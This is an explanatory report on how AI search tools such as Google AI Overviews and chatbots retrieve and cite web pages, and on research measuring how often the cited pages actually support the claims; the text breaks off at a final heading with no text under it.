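# How reliable are AI search answers? Citations, AI-written spam and the checking of niche technical questions

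## What is an AI search answer, and what does its citation promise?

An AI search answer is a prose answer that a language model writes from web pages it has retrieved, usually with links to them. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to produce more of it. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on language models and can search the web. Older search engines returned a ranked list of pages, and the user chose which to open and which to believe. AI search software makes those choices for the user, summarizes what it has found and puts the conclusion first.

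Citations are the part of an AI search answer that a reader new to the subject can most easily check. A language model's sentences are about as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right, so their style is little help in judging their accuracy. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the marker on a sentence "a promise about provenance", meaning that the link leads to where the sentence came from. Readers can easily take it to promise three further things, any of which can hold while the others fail: that the page supports the sentence, that the page is reliable, and that the sentence is therefore true.

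### From a question to a cited answer

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this process in working products. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the searches behind the replies. To compare the models, they also gave the same 1,000 user prompts from this collection to one model from each company.

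The system first determines whether to search at all. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The difference comes partly from the standing instructions each company gives its model and partly from the model itself. An older OpenAI model, o4-mini, searched on 634 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with those written for GPT-5.3-chat. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the o4-mini instructions raised its count only from 140 to 169. The same question typed into two chatbots may therefore produce one answer drawn from the web and another with no source that anybody can open.

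If the system does search, the model rewrites the question as one or more queries. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts ran to more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The queries used words from earlier turns of the conversation as well as from the latest message. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several at once, while Claude sent one at a time and processed the results before sending the next. Over successive rounds, the queries became more specific, with exact dates, places and names. Shortening a technical question carries an obvious risk, because if the query leaves out a version number, the search can't use it.

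A search tool then returns a short list of addresses, with the text of the pages or extracts from it. DeepSeek received about five addresses per query and ChatGPT about 14. The choice of product also determines much of what an answer can draw on. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were missing from Claude's, while the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent only in DeepSeek's.

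Last, the model writes the text and adds links, usually to a minority of the search results. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of the addresses returned to it, DeepSeek 34% and Grok under 2%. Nearly all the cited addresses came from the search results.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes systems in which the model adds citations as it writes, and others in which a separate step looks for a matching page after the text is finished. A link added afterwards cannot show where the sentence came from, because the sentence was written before the page was looked up. If the model cites as it writes, the page may have shaped the sentence, but the citation does not guarantee that it did.

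### Model memory and retrieved text

An AI search answer draws on both model memory, which is what the language model learned in training, and retrieved text, which is what the search has just supplied. Model memory is broad, but it stops at some date and has no pages that a reader could open. Researchers call the combination retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Its purpose is to base the answer on current documents that readers can check.

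A model that searches the web can still answer partly from memory. When Amani and colleagues split replies into single factual claims, they could match many to a cited page and others only to a page that the search had returned but the answer had not cited. Some claims matched no retrieved page and probably came from the model's memory. All three kinds can appear in one paragraph with no change in tone. For example, someone who asks about version 5 of a program may get two sentences from its current manual and a third from the model's memory of version 4, followed by a single link that seems to support all three.

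### Which products give such answers

An ordinary search result is a title, a web address and a short extract. The search engine ranks the result but adds no claims of its own about the subject.

An AI Overview is the AI search answer that Google places above the ranked links on its ordinary results page, without the user having to ask for it. A customised Gemini model writes it, working with Google's ranking system and database of facts (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*). Google describes the links in it as drawn from top web results. But when Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026, 29.8% of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so an AI Overview does more than summarise the list beneath it.

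Users choose to open a chatbot with search, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the conversation can run over many turns. As the 1,000-prompt comparison showed, not every reply involves a search. Links are the quickest sign that a reply did, though not a certain one.

A research agent, which companies often sell as "deep research", repeats the steps of a chatbot with search many times and writes a long report with citations. The report may have so many links that few readers will open them all.

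The boundaries between these products are changing. Google also offers AI Mode, a conversational form of search, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said in July that the company had combined it with AI Overviews in a single search experience. By November, Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, described AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional search as becoming one product. For a reader, the remaining practical difference is whether the words on the screen come from a web page or were written by a model.

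### How many people meet them

Google has by far the widest reach. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* in May that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. The separate Gemini app had reached 1 billion users by late October, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). These groups overlap, so the numbers cannot be added together. A monthly user may also have seen only one AI Overview and scrolled past it.

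Surveys come closer to what people read. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Of these, 60% said they ever read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not and 10% were unsure (*A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*). The share was 72% among people under 30 and 38% among those aged 65 and over. The true figures may be higher because, as Xu and colleagues point out, many users may not realise that they are reading AI-written text. Chatbots reach fewer people, but their use is growing fast. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026), based on the same research, reports that 49% of US adults had used one, up from 33% in 2024.

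How someone phrases a search matters as much as which product they use. Xu and colleagues ran a set of trending searches and got an AI Overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, 9.5% of the rest and 13.7% overall. Trending searches lean towards the news, so the overall rate may not carry over to everyday use, but the gap between questions and other searches is very wide. People with a practical problem tend to type a question, so they are much more likely than average to get an AI Overview.

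### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose an engineer is servicing a Tarnby P40, an invented water pump, and asks an AI search tool how tight the cover screws should be. The right figure is 9 newton metres (Nm, the unit of turning force) on revision A of the pump and 6 Nm on revision B. The engineer has a revision B and says so. The tool answers in one sentence with one link, and this answer raises four questions.

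Whether the claim is true depends on the pump, not on anything in the answer. Whether the cited page supports the claim, meaning that it states or clearly implies it, can be checked by comparing the two texts. Whether the model used the page, meaning that the page affected what the model wrote, depends on what happened inside the system. Whether the page is reliable depends on who published it, what they knew and whether anybody corrects their mistakes. Each row of the table has a different pattern of answers to these four questions.

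| What the engineer sees | What happened | True? | Supported? | Used? | Reliable page? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Nm, with a link to the maker's sales page | The model took the figure from a manual and linked the wrong page, which has only photographs and a price | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 9 Nm, with a link to a parts shop's blog | The blog gives 9 Nm for revision B, and the model copied it faithfully | No | Yes | Yes | No |
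| 6 Nm, with a link to the revision B manual | The model wrote the figure from memory, then attached a page that agreed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9 Nm, with a link to a manual covering both versions | The model read the row for revision A | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 Nm, with a link to an anonymous forum post | The person who posted it was guessing, and guessed right | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 Nm, with a link to the first printing of the revision B manual | The manual has a misprint that the maker later corrected in a service notice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

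All six links look alike on the screen. An engineer who opens the sales page won't find the figure there and may discard it, even though it is correct. One who opens the shop's blog will find the same wrong figure the answer gave, and will be worse off for having checked, because the figure now seems to have two sources when it has one. Wallat and colleagues note more generally that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation if the cited document contains false information. A score for how often links support their sentences would count the blog as a success and the sales page as a failure.

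Whether the model really used the page seems to matter little for a single fact that the reader looks up. If the manual gives 6 Nm, the engineer can tighten the screws to 6 Nm, however the model arrived at the number. It matters more when the reader does not look it up and takes the link as a sign that evidence produced the answer, because a model that writes from memory and then finds a page that agrees may have passed over other pages that disagreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and worry about it most in law and medicine, where the documents are hard enough that a reader cannot easily confirm support. They call a citation "faithful" only if the page supports the statement and also helped to cause it. The table lists these two conditions separately because a model can also draw on a page and misread it.

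A reader can check whether a cited page supports a claim by opening it, and can often judge the page's reliability from its publisher. Checking whether the claim is true may take a second, independent source. Readers cannot see whether the model used the page to produce its answer, so researchers have to test that by experiment. Khan and Bhuyan asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, who played the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, left the article about Ledger in place, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode. In their main test, roughly one citation in seven moved in this way on two of the three question sets built from Wikipedia. They did not test commercial products, and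 the pasted words are an artificial lure, so the rate does not measure how often everyday citations point to an unused page. The experiment does show that a few matching words could be enough to draw a citation, at least in this model.

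## How do researchers test whether a cited page supports a claim?

Researchers compare thousands of sentences with the pages they cite, so they need rules for what to check, what counts as support and how to add up the results. Different rules can give very different percentages for the same answer.

### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Researchers first split the answer into pieces. Sentences are the simplest unit, but one sentence can contain several facts, so some recent studies split the answer further into single factual statements, called atomic claims. For example, "The cover has eight screws, which need 6 Nm" contains two atomic claims. A language model usually does the splitting, and it also replaces words like "it" with what they refer to, so that each claim makes sense by itself. In a hand check of 100 AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that their model had missed about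 a sixth of the facts, although under 2% of the claims it listed were faulty.

A program then downloads the cited pages and strips out menus and advertisements. A person or a model judge (a language model that decides whether a page supports a claim) compares each claim with the pages cited for it. A common test is to put the words "according to this page" in front of the claim and ask whether the resulting sentence is accurate. The judge must ignore what it already knows about the subject, because the test measures whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. Finally, the researchers turn the verdicts into a score.

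### Citation recall and citation precision

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined two scores that later studies have adapted:

> Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need a source

> Citation precision = citations that help to support their statement ÷ all citations

Under their rules, every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "the sky is blue". Questions to the user and a chatbot's remarks about itself do not. A citation counts if the page fully supports the statement. A citation to a page that supports only part of the statement also counts if the cited pages together support all of it and none of them does so alone. Precision is the share of all citations that count.

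Each score makes up for a weakness in the other. An answer that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but almost no precision. If an answer had twenty sentences and only one link, a good one, its precision would be perfect but its recall would be 5%.

Suppose the engineer with the fictional Tarnby P40 pump, revision B, asks how to refit the cover and gets an answer with five sentences and six links.

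| Sentence | What the linked pages contain | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The cover has eight screws, which need 6 Nm. | Parts diagram: eight screws. Manual: 6 Nm | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| 2. The seal needs replacing whenever the cover comes off. | Manual: the same instruction | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3. The new seal is nitrile rubber and fits both revisions. | Shop page: nitrile rubber, but nothing about revisions | No | 0 of 1 |
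| 4. The screws go in crosswise. | No link | No | None to count |
| 5. The pump can run dry for 30 seconds. | Manual: 30 seconds. Sales page: nothing about running dry | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. The manual fully supports sentences 2 and 5, so F is 2. The two links on sentence 1 each support part of it and together support all of it, so P is also 2. Citation precision is (2 + 2) ÷ 6, or 67%.

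### From paid readers to automatic judges

Liu and colleagues had 34 paid workers do all the checking by reading AI search answers and the pages they cited. Between late February and late March 2023, the researchers put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

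YouChat accounts for much of the low recall because it often gave no citations. It scored 11.1%, while the other three engines averaged 65%. Precision ranged from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat. The order reversed when the workers rated how useful the answers seemed, with YouChat first and Bing Chat last. According to the researchers, this happened because Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased the pages it cited. This kept its citations accurate even when the copied text did not address the question.

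These figures describe products from early 2023 and are now out of date. The method was also slow and expensive, since each answer with citations took about four minutes to judge and cost about one dollar. When three people judged the same answers, any two of them gave the same verdict on a citation 82% of the time.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark meant to make the test cheap and repeatable. It replaced the human readers with a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another, and the live web with fixed collections of 100-word passages. It used 1,000 questions from each of three existing sets. The program scores precision by removing one citation at a time. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the sentence on its own and the remaining citations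 still support the sentence without it.

The March 2023 version of ChatGPT reached a citation recall of 73.6% on ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia as the source, and 51.1% on "why" and "how" questions from Reddit. When ChatGPT answered the factual questions from memory and a program then looked for a passage to match each sentence, recall fell to 26.7%, although the answers were nearly as correct.

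The automatic verdicts matched people's on 85% of the recall decisions and 78% of the precision decisions. On the factual questions, overall recall was 75.3% according to the program and 74.7% according to people. But the agreement weakened when Gao and colleagues used the automatic score to choose answers. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. The automatic score rose by 8.6 points, while the human score rose by 4.6, just over half as much. A developer who tunes a product to score well with an automatic judge risks overestimating its improvement in the same way.

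Later researchers kept recall and precision as scores but changed much else about the tests. Many went back to using live web pages, and general language models took over judging whether a page supports a claim. A survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), describes versions of recall and precision that count atomic facts. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that grading support on a two- or three-level scale is a poor measure of a citation's quality. Their method also considers the user's question and the other pages that the search returned.

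### How the rules move the headline number

The table below scores the pump answer under seven sets of rules.

| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences; those without a link fail | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| The same, with half a mark for partial support | 3.5 of 5 (70%) |
| Sentences with a link only | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Atomic claims; those without a link fail | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Atomic claims with a link only | 5 of 6 (83%) |
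| Atomic claims with a link; only a contradiction fails | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Whole answers; every sentence needs full support | 0 of 1 (0%) |

How a study treats uncited statements can greatly affect its results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected AI Overviews for 3,474 health questions in September 2026. Their model judge rated 47.1% of the cited statements it could score as supported. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation, and the researchers reported these separately. Counting them as failures would have lowered the figure to 33%. The first figure measures how far a reader can trust a link, and the second measures how much of the answer a reader could verify from its links.

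A claim is unsupported if the cited page contradicts it or never mentions it. Contradiction is usually the worse fault, because the answer has got its own source wrong. A study that counts only contradictions will report far fewer errors, but it will miss any invented claim that the cited page doesn't discuss. Judges also have trouble telling the two faults apart. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a check of 99 verdicts by a model judge on AI-written encyclopedia claims, 33 each of supported, contradicted and not settled by the evidence. Human experts put 37, 24 and 38 claims in those groups, and they disagreed with the judge most often over claims it had called contradicted. The share of supported claims is therefore safer to quote than the share of contradicted ones.

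The number of labels matters because many claims are only partly supported. With two labels, the judge has to count each borderline claim as supported or unsupported. Xu and colleagues used five, and counted a claim as consistent with its source even if the page supported it only in broader terms. Liu and colleagues would not have given such a claim full support if a detail was missing. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) gives partly supported claims half a mark, which raises the score of an answer that has many of them. But a page that covers the right pump and omits the torque setting doesn't help an engineer who needs that number.

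Researchers must also decide how much of the page to show the judge. A judge that sees only an extract may reject a claim that the next paragraph supports. Some systems also condense pages before the model reads them, so *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores citations twice, against the condensed text and against the original. A claim can match a faulty summary but have no support in the original page. The second score is more useful to readers, because they see only the original page when they click the link.

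A support rate measured per claim looks much better than one measured per answer. If 95% of claims had support and the failures fell at random, only about 60% of answers with ten claims would be fully supported.

### Pages that change or will not open

Researchers download the cited pages after the AI has written its answer. If a publisher edits a page in between, the judge compares the claim with a different version from the one the AI used, and may reject a good citation or accept a bad one. Saving the pages at the same time as the answer reduces this problem. Checking that the link works does not help, because an edited page still loads. The answer may change too. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) points out that studies of citation accuracy usually treat one answer as typical, although a second run of the same question may cite different pages.

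Some pages can't be fetched because they are behind a paywall or block automated visitors. Liu and colleagues had their readers mark these with a separate label. Xu and colleagues left out links to social media. They kept the visible part of paywalled pages, so a claim that depends on the hidden part could be wrongly judged unsupported.

Agnoli and colleagues excluded 2,618 statements for which the pages they could read gave no support and at least one other page would not load. Including these statements would raise their 47.1% support rate to 56% if the missing pages supported all of them, or lower it to 39% if the pages supported none.

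### Can one AI grade another?

Model judges may share the weaknesses of the models they grade. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged about 85% of citations correctly in a set of answers from Bing. It also notes that Bing's answers came from GPT-4, so the result may overstate GPT-4's accuracy as a judge. However, judging is a narrower task than answering, since the judge is given one claim and a page and does not have to search. Researchers can also measure a judge's accuracy by having people label the same pairs.

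*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), the first large comparison of this kind, combined seven sets of human verdicts, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Even GPT-3.5 with extra training for the task scored only about 80% on a measure where guessing scores about 50%. On specialist questions written by experts, the best judge scored about 62%. On the same questions, GPT-4 without extra training wrongly accepted a claim in 33% of all cases and wrongly rejected one in 8%. Giving GPT-3.5 stricter instructions mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

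Li and colleagues then examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66% of them, the model overlooked or misread a detail such as a number, date or name, or failed to draw an inference that people make easily. Another 27% arose because the human readers saw the whole page while the model saw only an extract, so some of these may be faults in the test rather than in the model.

Human assessors make mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems entered in a research competition. Choosing between full, partial and no support, they gave the same label in 56% of cases. GPT-4o's labels were again more generous, with "no support" for 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. Another person, who had not seen the earlier labels, then judged 537 disagreements and sided with GPT-4o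 about half the time and with the first assessor about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. When assessors could see GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement rose to 72%, so a human check of this kind is not fully independent.

Newer judges agree with people more often, and their errors tend to be too strict rather than too lenient. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compares DeepSeek-v4-flash with two people on 70 pairs of a medical claim and a quotation, again with three labels. The model's label matched one person's on 91% of the pairs and the other's on 89%, while the two people matched each other on 91%. Whenever the model and a person disagreed, the model gave the stricter label.

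Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had eight models judge 624 claims with citations from one long report, after planting errors in about 60% of the claims. The test builds on one by Onweller and colleagues, which checks whether a link opens, whether the page is on the subject and whether it supports the claim. The models rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of those that reversed the truth. They also rejected good citations, at rates from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. More expensive models were not reliably better judges. The test was unusually harsh because only 18% of the citations supported their claim, so these rates may not apply to ordinary answers.

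Some models still judge more strictly than others. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), one person labelled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that the person had accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient and agreed least with people. Xu and colleagues used a version of this model as their judge. Two studies of the same answers could therefore report different support rates because they used different judges.

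Errors in both directions can largely cancel out in the total, as they did in *LLMpedia*. If most errors are in one direction, researchers can estimate the bias from a sample that people have checked and correct for it. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, an open model built to compare AI-written text with source documents, and checked 100 of its verdicts by hand. People judged 67 of the 100 statements to be supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67 (76.1%) and 3 of the other 33 (9.1%). If p is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should accept 0.761p + 0.091(1 − p) of them all. It accepted 47.1% of the full set, and solving for p gives 56.7%. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

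## How often do AI Overviews and chatbots cite pages that do not support them?

In three 2026 tests of AI Overviews, the cited pages did not support 11%, 33% and about 43% of claims. The last figure is corrected for the judge's mistakes. Much of the spread probably comes from the tests rather than from Google's product, because the researchers asked different kinds of question and gave their judges different amounts of text. The three main tests of chatbots are older, and two of them measured something broader or narrower than support.

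### One claim in nine

The lowest figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 AI Overviews. These contained 61,212 links, with a median of eight per overview. A version of the language model Grok 4.1 split each overview into atomic claims, 12.9 on average, and looked for each claim in the full text of the pages the overview cited. The researchers excluded 92 overviews that had no claims or linked only to social media, which left 98,020 claims with a verdict.

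| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A page states the claim directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| A page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m.; a page gives that time only for 2025 |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* dates from 2024; one page has 2023 |
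| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon; a page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS; the pages name other sellers |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0% of claims that the researchers count as unsupported. They counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up, even if the link beside the sentence led to a different page. A reader who opens only the nearest link may therefore fail to find support more than 11% of the time.

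Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each row of the table, and agreed with 98, including all 60 in the three unsupported groups. The two mistakes, one in each of the first two rows, both overstated the support for a claim. So the model does not seem to have rejected supported claims, but it may have accepted some unsupported ones. At worst, if one in 20 accepted claims had no support, the unsupported share would be over 15%, but 40 accepted claims are too few to give a reliable estimate.

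The method could also have made the overviews look worse than they were. Xu and colleagues skipped links to social media, so a claim taken from a YouTube video would look unsupported. Of the 9,449 claims that the pages contradicted or did not mention, 5,658 came from overviews with at least one such link. Even if the unread pages supported all 5,658, the remaining 3,791 claims and the 1,367 on which the cited pages disagreed would make up 5.3% of the total. That assumption is very generous, since an overview with one link to Reddit can also contain errors unrelated to that link.

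Pages that changed before the researchers downloaded them were a particular problem for weather searches. Google takes temperatures and wind speeds from a data feed, and the linked sites update all day, so the model could reject accurate figures. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, 48.2% of claims had support. But this category had 128 overviews, and if they were of average length, they account for less than one of the 11 percentage points. After the researchers removed live-data searches from three other categories, support in every category except climate was between 85.9% and 94.8%.

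More than half of the overviews were about sport or entertainment, and only 86 were about technology. The subjects were also trending, which means many people had just written about them, so Google usually had plenty of pages to choose from. The rate on obscure subjects could be quite different.

The average is also a poor guide to any one overview, because repeating a search rarely produced the same set of links. When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the two overviews had identical sets of links in only 0.24% of cases. On average, about 16% of their combined links appeared in both.

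### Why more answers were clean than the average suggests

The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews. In the other 58.1%, at least one claim failed. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of failing, an overview with 12.9 claims would come through with no failures at this rate:

> 0.89^12.9 ≈ 0.22

The observed share is nearly twice that 22%.

Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length. Suppose half of them had 5 claims and half had 21, for an average of 13. If claims failed independently, 56% of the short overviews and 9% of the long ones would be fully supported, or 32% overall. Length is less likely to explain the worst overviews. If claims failed independently, fewer than 1 in 5,000 overviews with 13 claims would have support for fewer than half of them. But 205 of the 7,491 overviews (2.7%) had support for fewer than half of their claims,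 and 64 had support for none. Unless a great many of these had only one or two claims, failures must tend to occur together in the same overviews.

One would expect this if some overviews draw on the wrong pages or report live data, while others stay close to good pages. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

### Oumi's test for The New York Times

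Oumi ran a smaller test at the request of The New York Times. The start-up sells tools for building AI models, including models that check claims, so it gains if people conclude that AI answers need checking. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account of the test, also advertises its platform, but it explains the method in enough detail to show what the figures mean.

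The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers for testing language models. Oumi's software entered them into Google, took a screenshot of each AI Overview and collected the passages its links pointed to. Many of these links open a page at a particular passage, and Oumi kept only the overviews for which it could find every such passage. This left 1,609 from early 2026, when Gemini 3 generated the overviews. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether each overview answered the question correctly, and HallOumi++, its own unreleased model, to judge whether the passages supported what the overview said.

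The overviews answered 91% of the questions correctly, but only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported, which is Oumi's definition of trustworthy. The other 61% did not meet that definition. They include the 52% that gave the right answer but made at least one claim that the passages did not support, which seems to be the "50%" in the title. Of all 4,876 claims, 67% were supported. An overview could be rated correct despite unsupported claims because GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked every claim in the overview.

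Google objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. According to Webb, Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected set with about a quarter of the questions, but Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. This reasonably answers the complaint about wrong official answers, which could affect only the 91% and not the figures for support. It does not address the first complaint, because the corrected set has the same kind of question. Few people search for facts this obscure, so neither the 91% nor the 67% can be applied to Google searches in general.

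Webb says that people checked a sample of the model judges' verdicts and that the estimates allow for the errors they found. In the example given for HallOumi++, they checked 25 correct overviews and found that about 3% of its judgements were wrong.

Search Engine Land used the accuracy figure to estimate that, with more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. The estimate therefore assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. Only 13.7% of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran produced an AI Overview.

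### Did support fall with Gemini 3?

Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that 37% of correct answers lacked full support in October and 56% in February. Webb gives the same percentages, but as shares of all answers. The last row of the table shows them recalculated as shares of the correct answers.

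| | Gemini 2, late 2025 | Gemini 3, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Correct answers that had an unsupported claim | 42% | 60% |

The rise is about the same size either way. A bigger weakness is that the comparison covers only the 158 questions for which Oumi had a usable overview both times. If we treat the two rounds as separate samples, the 14-point fall in fully supported answers has a margin of error of about 11 points. Support on these questions probably fell, but by how much is very uncertain. The 158 questions also seem to have been easier than the rest. The overviews got 89% and then 94% of them right, compared with the 85% and 91% that The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives for the full rounds. If the newer overviews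 were longer, each also had more chances to include an unsupported claim, even if its individual claims were no less reliable.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb (Oumi) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending topics | Difficult factual questions |
| What the judge read | Full text of the cited pages | Only the passages the links pointed to |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi++ |
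| Claims per overview | About 13 | About 3 |
| Supported claims | 89% | 67% |
| Fully supported overviews | 41.9% | 39%, counting only correct ones |

The studies' results differ by 22 percentage points when counted per claim, but by only about three when counted per answer. Oumi's overviews contained far fewer claims, so each overview had fewer chances to contain an unsupported one.

The amount of text the judge read is an obvious reason for the gap per claim, since a judge that sees only an extract can miss support elsewhere on the page. Webb acknowledges that Google may have used text outside the linked passages, so some claims that Oumi rejected may have been well supported elsewhere on the same page.

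The questions differed just as much. Dozens of recent articles cover the topic of a trending search, and many repeat the same facts. The answer to a SimpleQA question may appear on only one page, and if the overview adds claims beyond that answer, there may be few sources to support them.

The judges may also have differed in strictness. Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient in the comparison of judges described earlier. In the check by Agnoli and colleagues, by contrast, the public version of HallOumi rejected about a quarter of the statements that people accepted. HallOumi++, a later model, may be less strict. Accepting claims that a page supports only in broader terms matters less. Without them, the support rate in the larger study would still be 84.6%.

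Neither team varied these features one at a time on the same overviews, so their results don't show how much of the gap each feature explains.

### Health questions in September 2026

The most recent of the three tests, the September 2026 study of health questions by Agnoli and colleagues, found a corrected support rate of 56.7%. But in the spring, Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of claims about health, a higher share than for any other subject.

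The two studies examined very different answers. The spring figure comes from 74 overviews for trending searches, while the September questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published for testing AI. The questions had a median length of 31 words and often included details of somebody's situation. In September, a statement also had to be supported by the pages cited for that statement, whereas in the spring, support from any page cited in the overview was enough. The September figure is therefore closer to what people would find if they asked a long personal question and opened the links beside each sentence.

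In one of the failures, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained it.

Of the 3,481 overviews that appeared, 327 had no links for a reader to check. On questions where a poor answer could do the most harm, such as whether somebody needed emergency care, 17.6% of overviews had no links, compared with 6.4% on the least risky questions. Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that those whose statements had better support from their sources were no more accurate than the others.

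### Are the cited pages better than ordinary search results?

Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the websites that AI Overviews cited with that of the websites on the first page of results for the same search. They used an existing score from 0 to 1, which combines several sets of ratings of news websites by experts and the public. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook 0.41. The result of the comparison depends on how far down the page a person reads.

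| First-page links counted | Average score, AI Overview links | Average score, first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The scores for AI Overview links differ slightly between rows because each comparison includes only the searches with enough rated websites. Social media accounts for half of all first-page links, many of them low on the page, but only 14% of the links in AI Overviews. Sources in the overview therefore tend to be slightly less credible than the top results but more credible than those at the bottom of the page.

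The September health study had a similar result. Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews' sources with only the first five search results, and the overviews' sources did worse on four of six credibility tests. They included more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer academic and government websites.

These scores would do little to help the engineer with the pump. The news-based score covered only 60% of the links in AI Overviews, and social media and companies' own websites made up most of the rest. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of the share of its claims that those sources supported.

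### What "60% wrong" means for chatbots

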